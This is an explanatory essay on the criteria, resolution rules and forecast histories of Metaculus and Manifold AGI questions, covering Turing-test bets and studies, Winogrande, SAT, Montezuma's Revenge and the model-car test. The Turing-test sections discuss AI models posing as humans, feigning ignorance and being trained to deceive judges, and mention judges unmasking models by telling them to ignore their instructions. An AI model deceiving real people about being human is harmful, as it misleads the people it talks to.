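The Loebner Prize was an annual contest in which judges chatted by text with a program and a human and tried to tell which was which. The silver medal was for the first program that judges couldn't distinguish from a human through text alone. No program ever won it, and the last contest was in 2019.

Metaculus' staff have to decide what would have won a prize that no longer exists. They found in old transcripts that judges had tested the chatbots with Winograd sentences, and concluded that the test needs reasonably well-informed judges who are trying to expose the AI. GPT-4.5 fooled ordinary participants in five-minute chats, which probably doesn't meet that standard.

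A judge can also recognize a commercial chatbot by habits that have little to do with intelligence. If asked how to make a chemical weapon, a chatbot will usually refuse politely and explain why, while a person might just say "how would I know?" A company could probably train a model to drop this habit for the test, but the question won't resolve unless some company makes the effort.

### Winograd sentences

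A Winograd sentence contains a pronoun that could refer to either of two things, and changing one word changes which one it refers to. In "Anna lent Ruth a coat because she was cold", "she" is Ruth. If "cold" is changed to "kind", "she" is Anna. A reader needs to know something about coats and people to get both right.

The criteria suggest Winogrande, a large collection of such sentences on which people score about 94%. It excludes sentences that a model could guess from word associations. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 got close to 90% on the original, much smaller set of Winograd sentences, but at most 78% on Winogrande. GPT-4 got 87.5%. So Mollick credited GPT-3 with passing a test that GPT-4 later narrowly failed.

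In 2022 a Google model passed 90% after extra training on Winogrande's own examples. A current general-purpose model would very likely pass 90% without that training, but companies have mostly stopped reporting scores on a benchmark this old.

### SAT mathematics

In 2016, the 75th percentile was 600 out of 800. OpenAI reported 700 for GPT-4 in March 2023, so reaching that score hasn't been the difficulty for years.

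The original text was difficult to satisfy because it allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, though it permitted other mathematics problems that were arguably distinct from the SAT. This limit was a sensible way to stop a system from memorizing past exams, and in 2020 a research group could have complied by choosing its data carefully. But companies now train on a large part of the public web, where practice exams are common, and they don't publish what they used. It seems very unlikely that a company would exclude SAT exams from a new frontier model's training data just to meet Metaculus's condition.

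Forecasters were still arguing about this limit in 2024. Later quotations of the criteria leave it out, so Metaculus seems to have dropped it, which would make the SAT the easiest of the four tests to document. If the limit still applies, it could keep the question open indefinitely, however good AI gets.

Metaculus can take a long time to rule on a result like this. In December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4's score, it still had not resolved a separate question, *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT*, which had closed with forecasters at 70%. Much of the remaining 30% was probably doubt about the wording.

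### Montezuma's Revenge

*Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1984 game in which the player guides an explorer through a pyramid full of traps. It became famous in AI research because programs that learn by trial and error did so badly at it. These programs improve by repeating whatever earned them points, but the game awards its first points only after a long series of correct moves, and most mistakes kill the explorer. In 2015, DeepMind's system for learning Atari games did well on many of them but scored about zero on this one.

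Exploring all 24 rooms is harder than finishing the first level. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), a player can finish the level after visiting only 15 rooms. Three of the four keys are enough if the player saves two of them until the third-to-last room. An AI with a high score may therefore never have seen the other nine rooms.

Specialized programs are now close to meeting this condition. *TopoExplore* (2026) tested Go-Explore, an algorithm that remembers promising positions and goes back to them before exploring further. It reached the last of the 24 rooms in 62% of runs, and the median successful run took 42 million frames. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so the limit in question 3479 is

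100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 60 frames = 21.6 million frames

The median successful run took about 194 hours, nearly twice the limit. Only about 31% of all runs succeeded within 42 million frames, though a few lucky ones may have succeeded within the limit of 21.6 million.

*TopoExplore* also tried a refinement that sends the program toward unvisited areas surrounded by visited ones. The program reached its fifth room after 0.69 million frames instead of 0.99 million, but the lead had faded by two million frames. Over the whole level, the refinement made almost no difference.

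None of these programs can hold a conversation, so none could settle the question alone. A general model has a better chance because it can reason about what a key is for. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels in unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra wrote down each game's rules as it worked them out and used them to plan.

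*Montezuma's Revenge* also needs precise timing, and large models respond slowly. But the criteria are stated in hours of play, so a tester could presumably pause the game while the model chooses each move. If the model chose a move every four frames and needed two hours of play, it would make 108,000 choices, which would cost about $1,100 at a cent each. By comparison, ARC Prize's two runs of Astra cost $26,000 and $19,000.

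The other possible objection, as with *Pokémon*, is that the model has read guides to the game, while the criteria require learning from "just visual inputs". Whoever wrote that in 2020 was probably thinking of programs that read the game's memory directly, not models that had read guides, but a strict resolver could still reject a model for having read them.

Forecasters seemed to think AI would soon be able to learn the game. In November 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which is about learning it in under 30 minutes, was April 2026. The median for question 3479 was October 2027 at about that time. The Montezuma question had only 62 forecasters and may not require all 24 rooms. But if AI could soon learn the game in a two-hundredth of the time question 3479 allows, something other than the game must account for most of the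 extra 18 months.

### Why nobody has settled it

Part of the delay may come from the requirement that one "unified" system pass all four tests. The system has to be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or to report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game, so four specialized programs behind one menu would not qualify. A current model that can read images easily meets this requirement if it plays the game itself. If it writes a separate program to play the game, careful judges could disagree about whether that is one system or two. One trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on No because of the Atari game and the unified requirement.

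The larger problem is whether a developer is motivated to settle the question. It can resolve after a direct demonstration, or after a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system meets the criteria, so a company could settle it with a few days of testing and a short announcement. *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, from gentic.news, quotes Mollick joking that the labs "could do the funniest thing right now". If people dispute the result, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

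A company would gain little from running the four tests. Customers don't choose an AI because it can navigate a 1984 video game, and researchers would have trouble publishing a paper that ran four old tests on a new model. The Turing test also takes more work than the other three, because somebody has to recruit informed judges and convince Metaculus staff that the design was fair.

The resolution date is also ambiguous. The question resolves to the first day on which the system "and its capabilities" are public, even if the judging comes later. If someone tested GPT-6 Astra in 2028 and it passed, the answer could be September 2026, when OpenAI launched it, or 2028, when people first learned that it could do all four things. The 2028 date seems closer to the text, but forecasters who expect the launch date to count have a good reason to put some probability on dates that have already passed.

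### "General AI" and the model car

Question 5121 also asks for a single unified system, with four harder tests:

- **Conversation.** It passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio. Judges try to unmask the AI, and Metaculus' administrators decide whether the test was well designed.
- **Assembly.** It controls a robot that builds a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for humans.
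- **Knowledge.** It averages at least 90% on MMLU, the exam covering 57 subjects.
- **Coding.** Its first answer passes every check on at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, the programming benchmark.

Metaculus has relaxed the knowledge test. It used to require at least 75% in every subject as well as a 90% average, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies that older wording. By February 2026 only the average was required, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. The change was probably a response to the kind of faulty test questions that could have complicated Barnett and Besiroglu's bet. OpenAI reported an average above 90% for its o1 model in 2024, so AI has met the remaining condition for some time.

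The coding test has a similar problem to the Winograd sentences. Current models write far longer programs than an interview question requires, but companies now rarely report APPS scores, so somebody would have to run the benchmark and sort out any faulty checks.

The model car test looks hardest now because it is the only one of the four that a better chatbot can't pass. Brundage and Marcus kept this kind of physical work out of their bet. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) divide the problem into perceiving a scene, understanding the state of the robot, and issuing actions that reliably change the physical world. They gave language models control of several robot bodies, including a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot. Assembling the car requires doing all three for hours, with small parts that are easy to drop and joints that are easy to force.

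Small error rates also add up over a long assembly. If the car takes 500 steps and the robot does each one correctly 99.5% of the time, it finishes only 8% of its cars unless it can repair its mistakes. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 61%.

The criteria make this easier in a few ways. A single demonstration is enough, and there is no limit on attempts, so even the robot with an 8% success rate would have a 57% chance of finishing at least one car in ten tries. The hardware can be purpose-built, and the word "equivalent" would let the administrators accept a different model kit. But the same unified system has to control the robot and hold the two-hour conversation, so a factory robot trained only on this kit wouldn't count.

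Question 5121 is easier to close than 3479 in one respect. A committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote that an AI could pass, apparently without waiting for a demonstration or for a developer to claim success.

### Why the date recedes while AI improves

In March 2026 Mollick pointed out that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026). The median for question 3479 was 18 October 2025 when the Manifold market about it opened. That date has passed, and the median is now nearly three years later.

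The table shows the community medians for both questions. Those for early 2026 come from Longterm Wiki, including its page *Metaculus AGI Question*.

| Date | Weakly general AI (3479) | General AI (5121) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably 2024 | 12 November 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| Probably 2024 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 | Metaculus |
| Probably 2024 | – | 29 November 2031 | Metaculus |
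| December 2024 | – | 1 January 2032 | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | August 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
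| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |

A slowdown in AI progress is the obvious explanation, but it doesn't fit the evidence. Todd predicted in March 2025 that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: larger training runs, reinforcement learning, more thinking time per answer, and better software around the models. So far they have, and his figures for the end of 2026 turned out too low. A slowdown should also have pushed both medians later, but between October 2025 and July 2026 the weaker question's median moved ten months later while the harder question's moved eight months earlier.

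A better explanation is simply that time passed. In August 2025 forecasters gave a 25% chance that the date for question 3479 would fall before 9 January 2026, a 50% chance that it would fall before 19 April 2027, and a 75% chance that it would fall before 5 June 2030. Drawing straight lines between these points puts about 29% of the probability before 20 March 2026. By then the question was still open, so a forecaster who had learned nothing else would remove that 29% and divide the remaining 71% in half. The new median is the date at which the old forecast reached

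0.29 + 0.71 / 2 ≈ 0.64

By March 2026, the passage of time alone would have moved the median from April 2027 to about February 2029, or to about November 2028 if the probability instead declines gradually toward later dates. The actual median was April 2028, so it had moved 12 months rather than 19 to 22. For July 2026, the same calculation gives a median between May and July 2029, but the actual median was August 2028.

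(This is approximate, because different people forecast at different times and some of them think an existing system will count.)

So whatever else forecasters learned made them somewhat more optimistic on balance, even though the date receded. But the improvement was less than a year, which is very little for a period in which AI progressed so quickly.

Better AI may have made so little difference because there was nobody to run the tests. Suppose an AI could already pass all four, and each year there was a 30% chance that somebody would prove it. The question would then have a 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% chance of staying open for two years, so the median would always be about two years away, however much AI improved. The actual median was between 2.0 and 2.1 years away each time from October 2025 to July 2026. Other explanations could produce the same pattern, but this one also fits the nature of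 the tests.

Neither explanation accounts for the biggest move in the table. The median for question 5121 moved more than three years later in eight months, from April 2030 in February 2025 to June 2033 in October. The passage of time alone could explain this only if forecasters had put at least a fifth of their probability before November 2025, and in February they put only a quarter of it before October 2026. Some of them must have changed their minds, or a different group became more active, which would move the median because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. The shift is still small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In October 2025, the middle half of their distribution ran from 2028 to 2045.

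### Do forecasters read the fine print?

Critics of these questions suspect that many people ignore the criteria and just answer "when will AGI arrive?" The SAT limit provides some evidence for this. While it applied, anyone who took it literally should have expected the question to stay open for a very long time, because no company was likely to comply or be able to prove that it had. Yet the median forecast was only a few years away. Forecasters may have expected Metaculus to be lenient, but it seems at least as likely that many hadn't thought about the limit.

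Answers to a related question give another reason for suspicion. In October 2025, forecasters' median for the time between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI was 32.8 months. Adding that to the October 2027 median for weak AGI gives the middle of 2030, three years before the median for an AI that can build a model car. Medians can't simply be added when the distributions have long tails, and a correct calculation could easily push superintelligence back to about 2033, but that is still about when forecasters expect the model car. It is also strange to measure the time to superintelligence from an SAT score and an Atari game. People who answer this way are probably imagining something much more capable than the criteria require.

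The criteria can be too easy in some ways and too hard in others. Every test in the two questions except the model car is fairly short, so an AI could pass them and still be unable to do an office job that requires weeks of connected work. An AI could also replace most office workers without resolving question 5121, because it couldn't control a robot's hands. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that whatever resolves 5121 won't deserve to be called AGI. Only seven people had traded, so this is closer to a straw poll than a market. Its creator will decide the answer partly by whether the system has basic limitations that would stop it from, say, running a company or developing new medicines.

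Fixed criteria make a forecast checkable, just as written terms do for a bet. If Metaculus let everyone forecast their own idea of AGI, it would have no common outcome to score them against. Someone who dislikes the Atari game requirement can write a better question, but Metaculus shouldn't quietly reinterpret the old one to suit them.

This is a good defense of how Metaculus resolves questions, but not of how people quote the medians. A forecaster who ignores the criteria will eventually lose points, but until then the median mixes forecasts about the tests with forecasts about AGI. The criteria have also changed somewhat. Removing the 75% floor brought question 5121 closer to what its author presumably wanted, but it also means that forecasters in 2021 and 2026 were answering slightly different questions.

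Question 5121 is the better guide to when AI will match people, because passing its assembly test would take a real advance in robotics. The median for question 3479 is mostly a forecast of when somebody will choose to run four old tests, so a journalist who quotes it as the date of AGI is likely to mislead readers.

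## Can a long Turing test decide whether AGI has arrived?

Both Metaculus questions on AGI include a Turing test, as does a $20,000 bet from 2002, and several other questions on Metaculus and Manifold are almost entirely about one. If an AI passed a long version with expert judges, that would be good evidence that AGI had arrived, but failing would be much weaker evidence that it had not. Nobody appears to have run such a test yet.

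Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. People who write bets keep using it because it lets them avoid defining intelligence or agreeing on a list of tasks. A judge can ask about chess, grief or the plot of a film, so an AI can't memorize the answers as it could for a fixed exam. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a LessWrong post, argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions in question 3479 because it is the only adversarial one. The judges want the AI to fail, and they can change tactics when a question doesn't work.

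### The bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet against him. Their bet was the first on Long Bets, a project that, according to Wired, Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly started to bring money and accountability into debates about the future. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

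*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. A committee of three runs the test. Each bettor joins it or names a substitute, and those two choose the third member. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, chooses. The committee then picks three judges, and three people the judges don't know to compete with the computer. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours apiece, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. All four candidates try to seem as human as possible and may invent a life story.

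The computer has to meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges say it is human.
2. Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three humans.

The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. If the judges couldn't tell the four candidates apart, and each judge ranked them at random and called the lowest-ranked one the machine, the computer would pass a trial only 56% of the time, as would a fourth human who secretly took its place.

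The rules also require at least three trials but don't say how many the computer must pass. The same computer would succeed 92% of the time if it had to pass at least one of three, but only 18% of the time if it had to pass all three. The committee can fill in details like this, and it would be wise to do so before anyone knows whom the answer favors.

Kapor argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that a computer without a human's body, senses and emotions can't have human experiences, and will therefore give itself away to "a smart judge bent on exposing it". Kurzweil expected machines to acquire much of their knowledge by reading scanned books. Kapor replied that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of what they learn this way is tacit, so no book contains it.

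According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil argued that scientists would reverse-engineer the human brain and use what they learned to write programs that think like people. He also thought this research was accelerating. Today's language models learned mostly from text, and building them did not require reverse-engineering a brain.

### Matthew Barnett's question

Matthew Barnett, who conceded his bet against short timelines in 2023, also wrote Metaculus question 11861, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). He defines each adjective:

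- **Long:** the AI communicates with judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- **Informed:** the judges and the human participants all have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails.
- **Adversarial:** the judges do their best to unmask the AI, and the human participants do their best to show that they are human.

The AI passes Barnett's test if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five humans, at least half the judges only have to rank it above one of them. If three judges ranked an AI and five humans at random, the AI would pass 93% of the time, compared with 56% under the rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. Barnett's pass mark is therefore more lenient, and his test is difficult because of the human participants. An expert who knows which tasks language models do badly can perform them in front of the judge, and the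 AI has to keep up.

In the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, every judge gets two hours with every candidate. The definition of "long" in Barnett's question, read literally, would allow an AI to talk to twelve judges for ten minutes each. Metaculus' administrators have to decide whether the test was well designed, and they would probably reject one with such short conversations.

In February 2025 the community median for this question was 4 December 2028, and by October it had moved to 10 May 2029. The October forecast gave a 25% chance of a date before 9 November 2026. That day has passed, apparently without a qualifying test, and ruling out those earlier dates would by itself move the median to about 2031.

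Barnett (2020) had earlier asked about the Kurzweil–Kapor bet itself in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. In October 2025, forecasters gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass. That is surprisingly high, since the forecast for question 11861 implied only about a 54% chance of an AI passing Barnett's test by the same date. Part of the gap makes sense because the bet's rules provide for a final test in 2029, while question 11861 depends on somebody volunteering to run one, and the judges in the bet don't have to be AI experts. Different people also answered the two questions, and some of the forecasts may be old. Manifold traders were much less confident about the bet, giving AI a 52% chance in November 2025 in a market listed beside *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*.

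### Five minutes, then fifteen

The result people usually cite comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Participants held two text conversations side by side, one with another participant and one with an AI, and after five minutes said which was the human. They picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when the researchers had told the model to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When the researchers gave it no persona, only some background information and the instruction to convince a Turing test judge that it was human, the rate fell to 36%.

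In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) added a 15-minute version, which seems to be the longest published Turing test of recent models. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 17% of the time, so they weren't just guessing.

The extra time may have helped them. Among people recruited from the same website, LLaMa's rate was 65% in the five-minute test and 56% in the longer one, but each figure comes from roughly 140 or 150 games, so the drop could easily be chance.

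An AI that scores above 50% in the five-minute and 15-minute tests might still do badly in a two-hour one. The median conversation had eight messages in the five-minute test and 22 in the 15-minute test. At the 15-minute test's pace, a two-hour conversation would have 176 messages, about half of them from the AI. If each of the AI's messages had a 1% chance of revealing that it is an AI, it would go undetected in 96% of five-minute conversations, 90% of 15-minute ones and 41% of two-hour ones.

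The judges were also ordinary people who mostly didn't try very hard to catch the AI. In the five-minute tests, they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges did best when they said something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions, such as by telling it to ignore them. The judges who used these tactics may have been better to begin with, but experts would surely try them too.

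The 73% rate also shows that GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from the human participants, since a judge who was wrong 73% of the time could reverse every verdict and be right 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 differed from the participants in ways that made judges think it was the human, and a judge who had studied the transcripts could learn to use those differences to identify it. Jones and Bergen suggest that the real people might have done equally well if somebody had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old too.

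The experiments count against part of Kapor's argument. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies, probably because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. A model apparently didn't need any tacit knowledge of these experiences to get through a five-minute conversation. Two hours with a judge who keeps asking for details would be a much better test of Kapor's claim.

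### Objections to the test

The most practical objection to a long Turing test is that nobody may run it. A trader commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market that borrows its test from Barnett's question and the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, doubted that anyone had planned one. AI companies have no more reason to run it than to run the tests in question 3479, and the experts would have to give up several days. Cost isn't much of an obstacle. Three trials under the bet's rules would take 72 hours of the judges' time and 54 hours of the human participants' time, which at $200 an hour comes to about $25,000. Kurzweil, Kapor or another committee member can call for an early test by paying for it.

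Developers also train their models not to pose as people. Another trader on the same market argued that nobody would ever train an AI to lie well enough, which "pretty much guarantees" that Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules. That claim seems too strong. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones says it is relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans, at least in conversations as short as his. Anyone can also retrain a model whose weights are public, such as LLaMa. But the most capable models usually don't have public weights, so an outsider would have to enter a weaker one or rely on a prompt that holds up for two hours.

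Expert judges may also recognize a very capable system by chatbot habits such as polite refusals. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more rounds of the test, were better at spotting the models, but the later experiments found no consistent effect of either. None of the experiments set out to recruit AI experts, though, and people who work with these models every day probably have some advantage.

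An AI can also give itself away by being too capable. In the five-minute tests, judges who took a lack of knowledge as a sign that they were talking to a human were especially likely to be right. So the machine has to pretend to be ignorant of most things and slow at arithmetic. Kapor's essay is about how difficult it is to imitate a person, and Kurzweil accepted a test of imitation, so it seems fair for Kapor to win because the AI was too capable, though some people think this would violate the spirit of the bet.

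Finally, many humans would fail the test. In the 2023 study, judges recognized real people as human in only 66% of games. Comparing the AI with people in the same test partly solves this problem, since the AI only has to do about as well as they do. Barnett's 20% rule helps more, because the AI can pass if just one of five humans is unconvincing.

### False passes and false failures

These objections mostly concern false failures, in which judges reject a system that has the ability they are looking for. Short tests have produced both false failures and false passes, in which judges accept a system that lacks the ability.

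| Mistake | Example | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False pass | In 2014 people announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed | It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its odd answers |
| False pass | Judges picked ELIZA over a real person in 23% of five-minute games | Some thought an AI wouldn't be so rude |
| False failure | Judges picked GPT-4.5 in only 36% of games when it had no persona | The same model reached 73% with better instructions |
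| False failure | Judges mistook real people for machines in about a third of games in 2023 | The people didn't match the judges' idea of a human |

A longer test with expert judges should produce far fewer false passes. Kurzweil rejected the Goostman claim after talking to the program, although accepting it would have helped his side of the bet. But a longer test probably produces more false failures, because a capable AI has more chances to reveal that it isn't human by refusing a request or showing more knowledge than a person would have.

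This is why a pass would be much more informative than a failure. Suppose an AGI would pass the two-hour test 40% of the time and a lesser system 2% of the time. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is an AGI should raise that to 95% if it passes, but lower it only to 38% if it fails. If an AGI would pass a five-minute test 80% of the time and a lesser system 60%, a pass would raise the same person's estimate only to 57%. These percentages are invented, but a pass will be more informative than a failure on any test that a lesser system would very rarely pass and an AGI would fairly often fail.

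One trader on Manifold defended the Turing test, arguing that it is deliberately biased against the AI so that a pass would leave no room for doubt.

That is also too strong, because the 2% could be an underestimate for a system trained specifically to deceive judges, and two hours of conversation can't show whether an AI could finish a month-long project. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) proposes adding voice, video and unexpected events, which would make the test harder to game. It also cites an experiment in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 as a machine in nine of ten conversations of about seven minutes. In The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposes replacing the test with a "Turing-AGI Test" for checking claims that AGI has arrived.

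### If Kurzweil or Kapor concedes

The bet could also end without a test if one man conceded. Kapor might decide that AI is obviously good enough, or Kurzweil might decide that nobody will build a system that will pretend to be human for two hours. The rules don't mention conceding, but the money goes to charity either way, so neither man would lose much except pride. Neither appears to have conceded. According to La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*, Kurzweil still expects a machine to pass by 2029.

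A concession by Kapor would affect the forecasting questions based on the bet in different ways, and one trader expected chaos on the prediction markets. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* resolves according to the Long Now Foundation's announcement of a winner, so it could resolve Yes even if no AI had ever taken the test. In that case, the market on which model passes first would have no correct answer, and its rules allow moderators to decide the outcome or cancel the market. Barnett's 2020 question is whether an AI will "complete" the test, so forecasters who had said Yes would have been right about the bet but arguably wrong about the question.

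Question 11861 wouldn't resolve, because it requires a published account of a test that an AI passed. It also accepts a suitable test from any organizer, so it doesn't depend on a single contest, unlike Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021). That contest had last taken place in 2019, and Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous about a month after it opened.

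## Who decides Manifold's AGI markets, and by what rule?

The creator of a Manifold market normally decides how it resolves, but the creator of one widely traded series on AGI deleted their account, so the site's moderators now decide. They start from the result of another market, whose creator has bet heavily that AGI won't arrive in the next few years.

The normal arrangement works well enough when the creator stays around and the answer is clear. Manifold's *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks* tested a prediction that, before 2026, AI would beat any human at any computer task a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. The creator promised to judge the result subjectively, asked people for counterexamples, and resolved the market No on 17 January 2026.

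### RemNi's definition

A Manifold user called RemNi created 25 markets on whether AGI would arrive by a given year, the last of them about 2048. By 1 November 2025, 341 people had traded about 290,000 mana in *Will we get AGI before 2026?* alone. All the markets define an AGI as a system that can "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can", which includes reasoning, planning, learning quickly and learning from experience. A market resolves Yes if somebody creates such a system and publicly announces it before the deadline.

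*Forecasting AGI* called these criteria relatively subjective but good enough. That may be true for a forecast, but whoever resolves the market needs to know what counts as learning from experience. A trader on Manifold pointed out that a strict reading might require an AI to retrain itself constantly, while a loose one might accept the notes Claude kept while playing *Pokémon*.

In early 2026, an account run by three copies of Claude Opus 4.6 commented on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* that they were not AGI, partly because they could learn from mistakes only by writing notes. Those notes would meet the requirement on the loose reading.

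RemNi had meant to fill this gap but left without adding a list of criteria. An early commenter, evidently RemNi, wrote that no list had seemed right yet and promised to stay close to the general consensus on what AGI means. Manifold labels the commenter as having predicted No, so RemNi apparently had a stake in the outcome too.

### A moderator with a stake

In March 2025 a moderator called dreev told traders that RemNi had deleted their account, and asked whether the series should follow "AGI When?", a Manifold market based on a long Turing test. The site uses "AGI When?" for its countdown to AGI, which made the market prominent. The series also needed to follow a market where somebody could answer traders' questions.

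Many traders objected to the proposed rule. According to dreev's own summary on Manifold, many had bet No because they thought RemNi would never resolve Yes based on a Turing test, and the proposal would have changed the terms after they had bet. Others complained that it dropped the requirement to learn quickly, or that they would end up betting on when somebody would hold the test.

One trader thought RemNi's criteria were already clear and asked why anyone should change them. Dreev replied that they were clear only in the sense that no AI met them yet. He was right, because a definition can easily rule out the chatbots of 2025 and still be little help in judging a system that almost qualifies.

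Dreev also disclosed that he was betting heavily on No. He expected an AI to pass the Turing test before it could replace a remote worker, so his proposal would probably have helped Yes bettors. But traders had only his word that the Turing test was easier. A user called Primer, who had no position, suggested on Manifold involving moderators without positions and giving traders in all the related markets a say. People were already trading on the differences between RemNi's markets and their possible replacements.

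Primer also proposed cancelling the whole series and starting again with better criteria. After a cancellation, a trader who had spent 1,000 mana on Yes shares at 20% and sold them at 60% would have to return the 2,000 mana profit, perhaps years later. One opponent said this risk makes the site worse for long-term markets. Another thought RemNi's learning requirement made the series better than the Metaculus questions that might replace it.

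The case against cancelling seems stronger, because the vague wording would matter only in a year when an AI came close to qualifying. A moderator could easily resolve the earlier markets.

### A rule that works in one direction

On 2 November 2025 another moderator, Stralor, added a rule to the series. Its baseline is *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, a Manifold market created by dreev. If dreev's market resolves No for a given year and every earlier year, RemNi's market for that year also resolves No. If dreev's market resolves Yes, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty", using a comment under the 2026 market as guidance, according to Manifold.

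Stralor's rule answers one of the main objections to dreev's test of whether an AI can replace a remote worker. A trader had argued that an AI might replace a programmer without learning from experience, which RemNi's definition of AGI requires. Under the rule, moderators could resolve RemNi's market No even if such an AI had led dreev to resolve his Yes.

The rule also makes a Yes resolution less likely than it would be under RemNi's text alone, because dreev's criteria take cost into account and RemNi's don't. Suppose an AI could do any intellectual task, but worked no faster than a person and cost $500 an hour when a person would charge $50. It would fit RemNi's definition, but dreev's market would resolve No, so RemNi's would have to resolve No too.

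For RemNi's market to resolve Yes, two decisions have to go that way:

chance of Yes in RemNi's market = chance of Yes in dreev's market × chance that the moderators then agree

If traders expect the moderators to agree 80% of the time, a price of 15% in RemNi's market corresponds to about 19% in dreev's.

Dreev still has a conflict of interest, because he was betting on No in RemNi's series and a No ruling in his own market would now settle that series without further review. People had traded about 40 times as much mana in RemNi's 2026 market as in dreev's, so his ruling would have a much larger effect outside his market than inside it. Traders therefore need to know how he plans to decide.

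### The drop-in remote worker

Dreev took his test from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected AI to become a "drop-in remote worker". The passage Khoja quotes in *AI and Its Consequences* describes an agent that joins a company, is onboarded like a new employee, and messages colleagues. It can plan, correct its own errors, and spend the equivalent of several weeks finishing a large project alone.

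Dreev liked this test because it is hard to pass on a technicality, but doesn't require AI to have turned the world upside down. By 30 October 2025 he had settled several points on Manifold:

- The AI doesn't need physical skills.
- It doesn't have to be available to the public, though dreev will lean towards disbelieving a company's claims about it.
- An AI that is both slower and more expensive than a person doesn't count. One that is slower but much cheaper might.
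- If employers prefer a person only for legal, ethical or public-relations reasons, that doesn't count against the AI.

He was less definite about how good the AI has to be. In early April 2025 he suggested that employers hiring for remote jobs should generally prefer the AI to a human. They could do better with a human only by paying a fortune for a rare superstar or by saving money on somebody barely literate.

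A week later he proposed using the performance levels from a Google DeepMind paper, and said that he still had to choose between "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso". On DeepMind's scale, competent means at least as good as the median skilled adult, and virtuoso means as good as the top 1%. The choice could easily move the date by several years. Dreev had apparently not chosen by the end of October, three days before Stralor tied RemNi's series to his market.

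An older version of dreev's criteria on Manifold made passing a long Turing test necessary but not sufficient. After traders objected that an honest AI might fail, he made passing neither necessary nor sufficient. He warned in capitals that nobody should trade until the criteria were ready, but 40 people had traded by then, including him.

Primer suggested using the market as a draft, cancelling it once the wording was final, and reopening it, perhaps with a different host. Dreev thought a market that was certain to be cancelled would be worse, since anyone who disliked the changing criteria could wait to trade. Waiting protects careful traders, but not those who miss the warning and bet on their own idea of AGI.

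Dreev defended trading in his own market. He creates markets mostly to bet in them, and he argued that traders should care more about whether a creator is trustworthy than whether the creator has a position. An honest creator might even lean against their own position for fear of seeming biased. He thought a creator who trades but explains every decision is better than one who doesn't trade and leaves the criteria vague.

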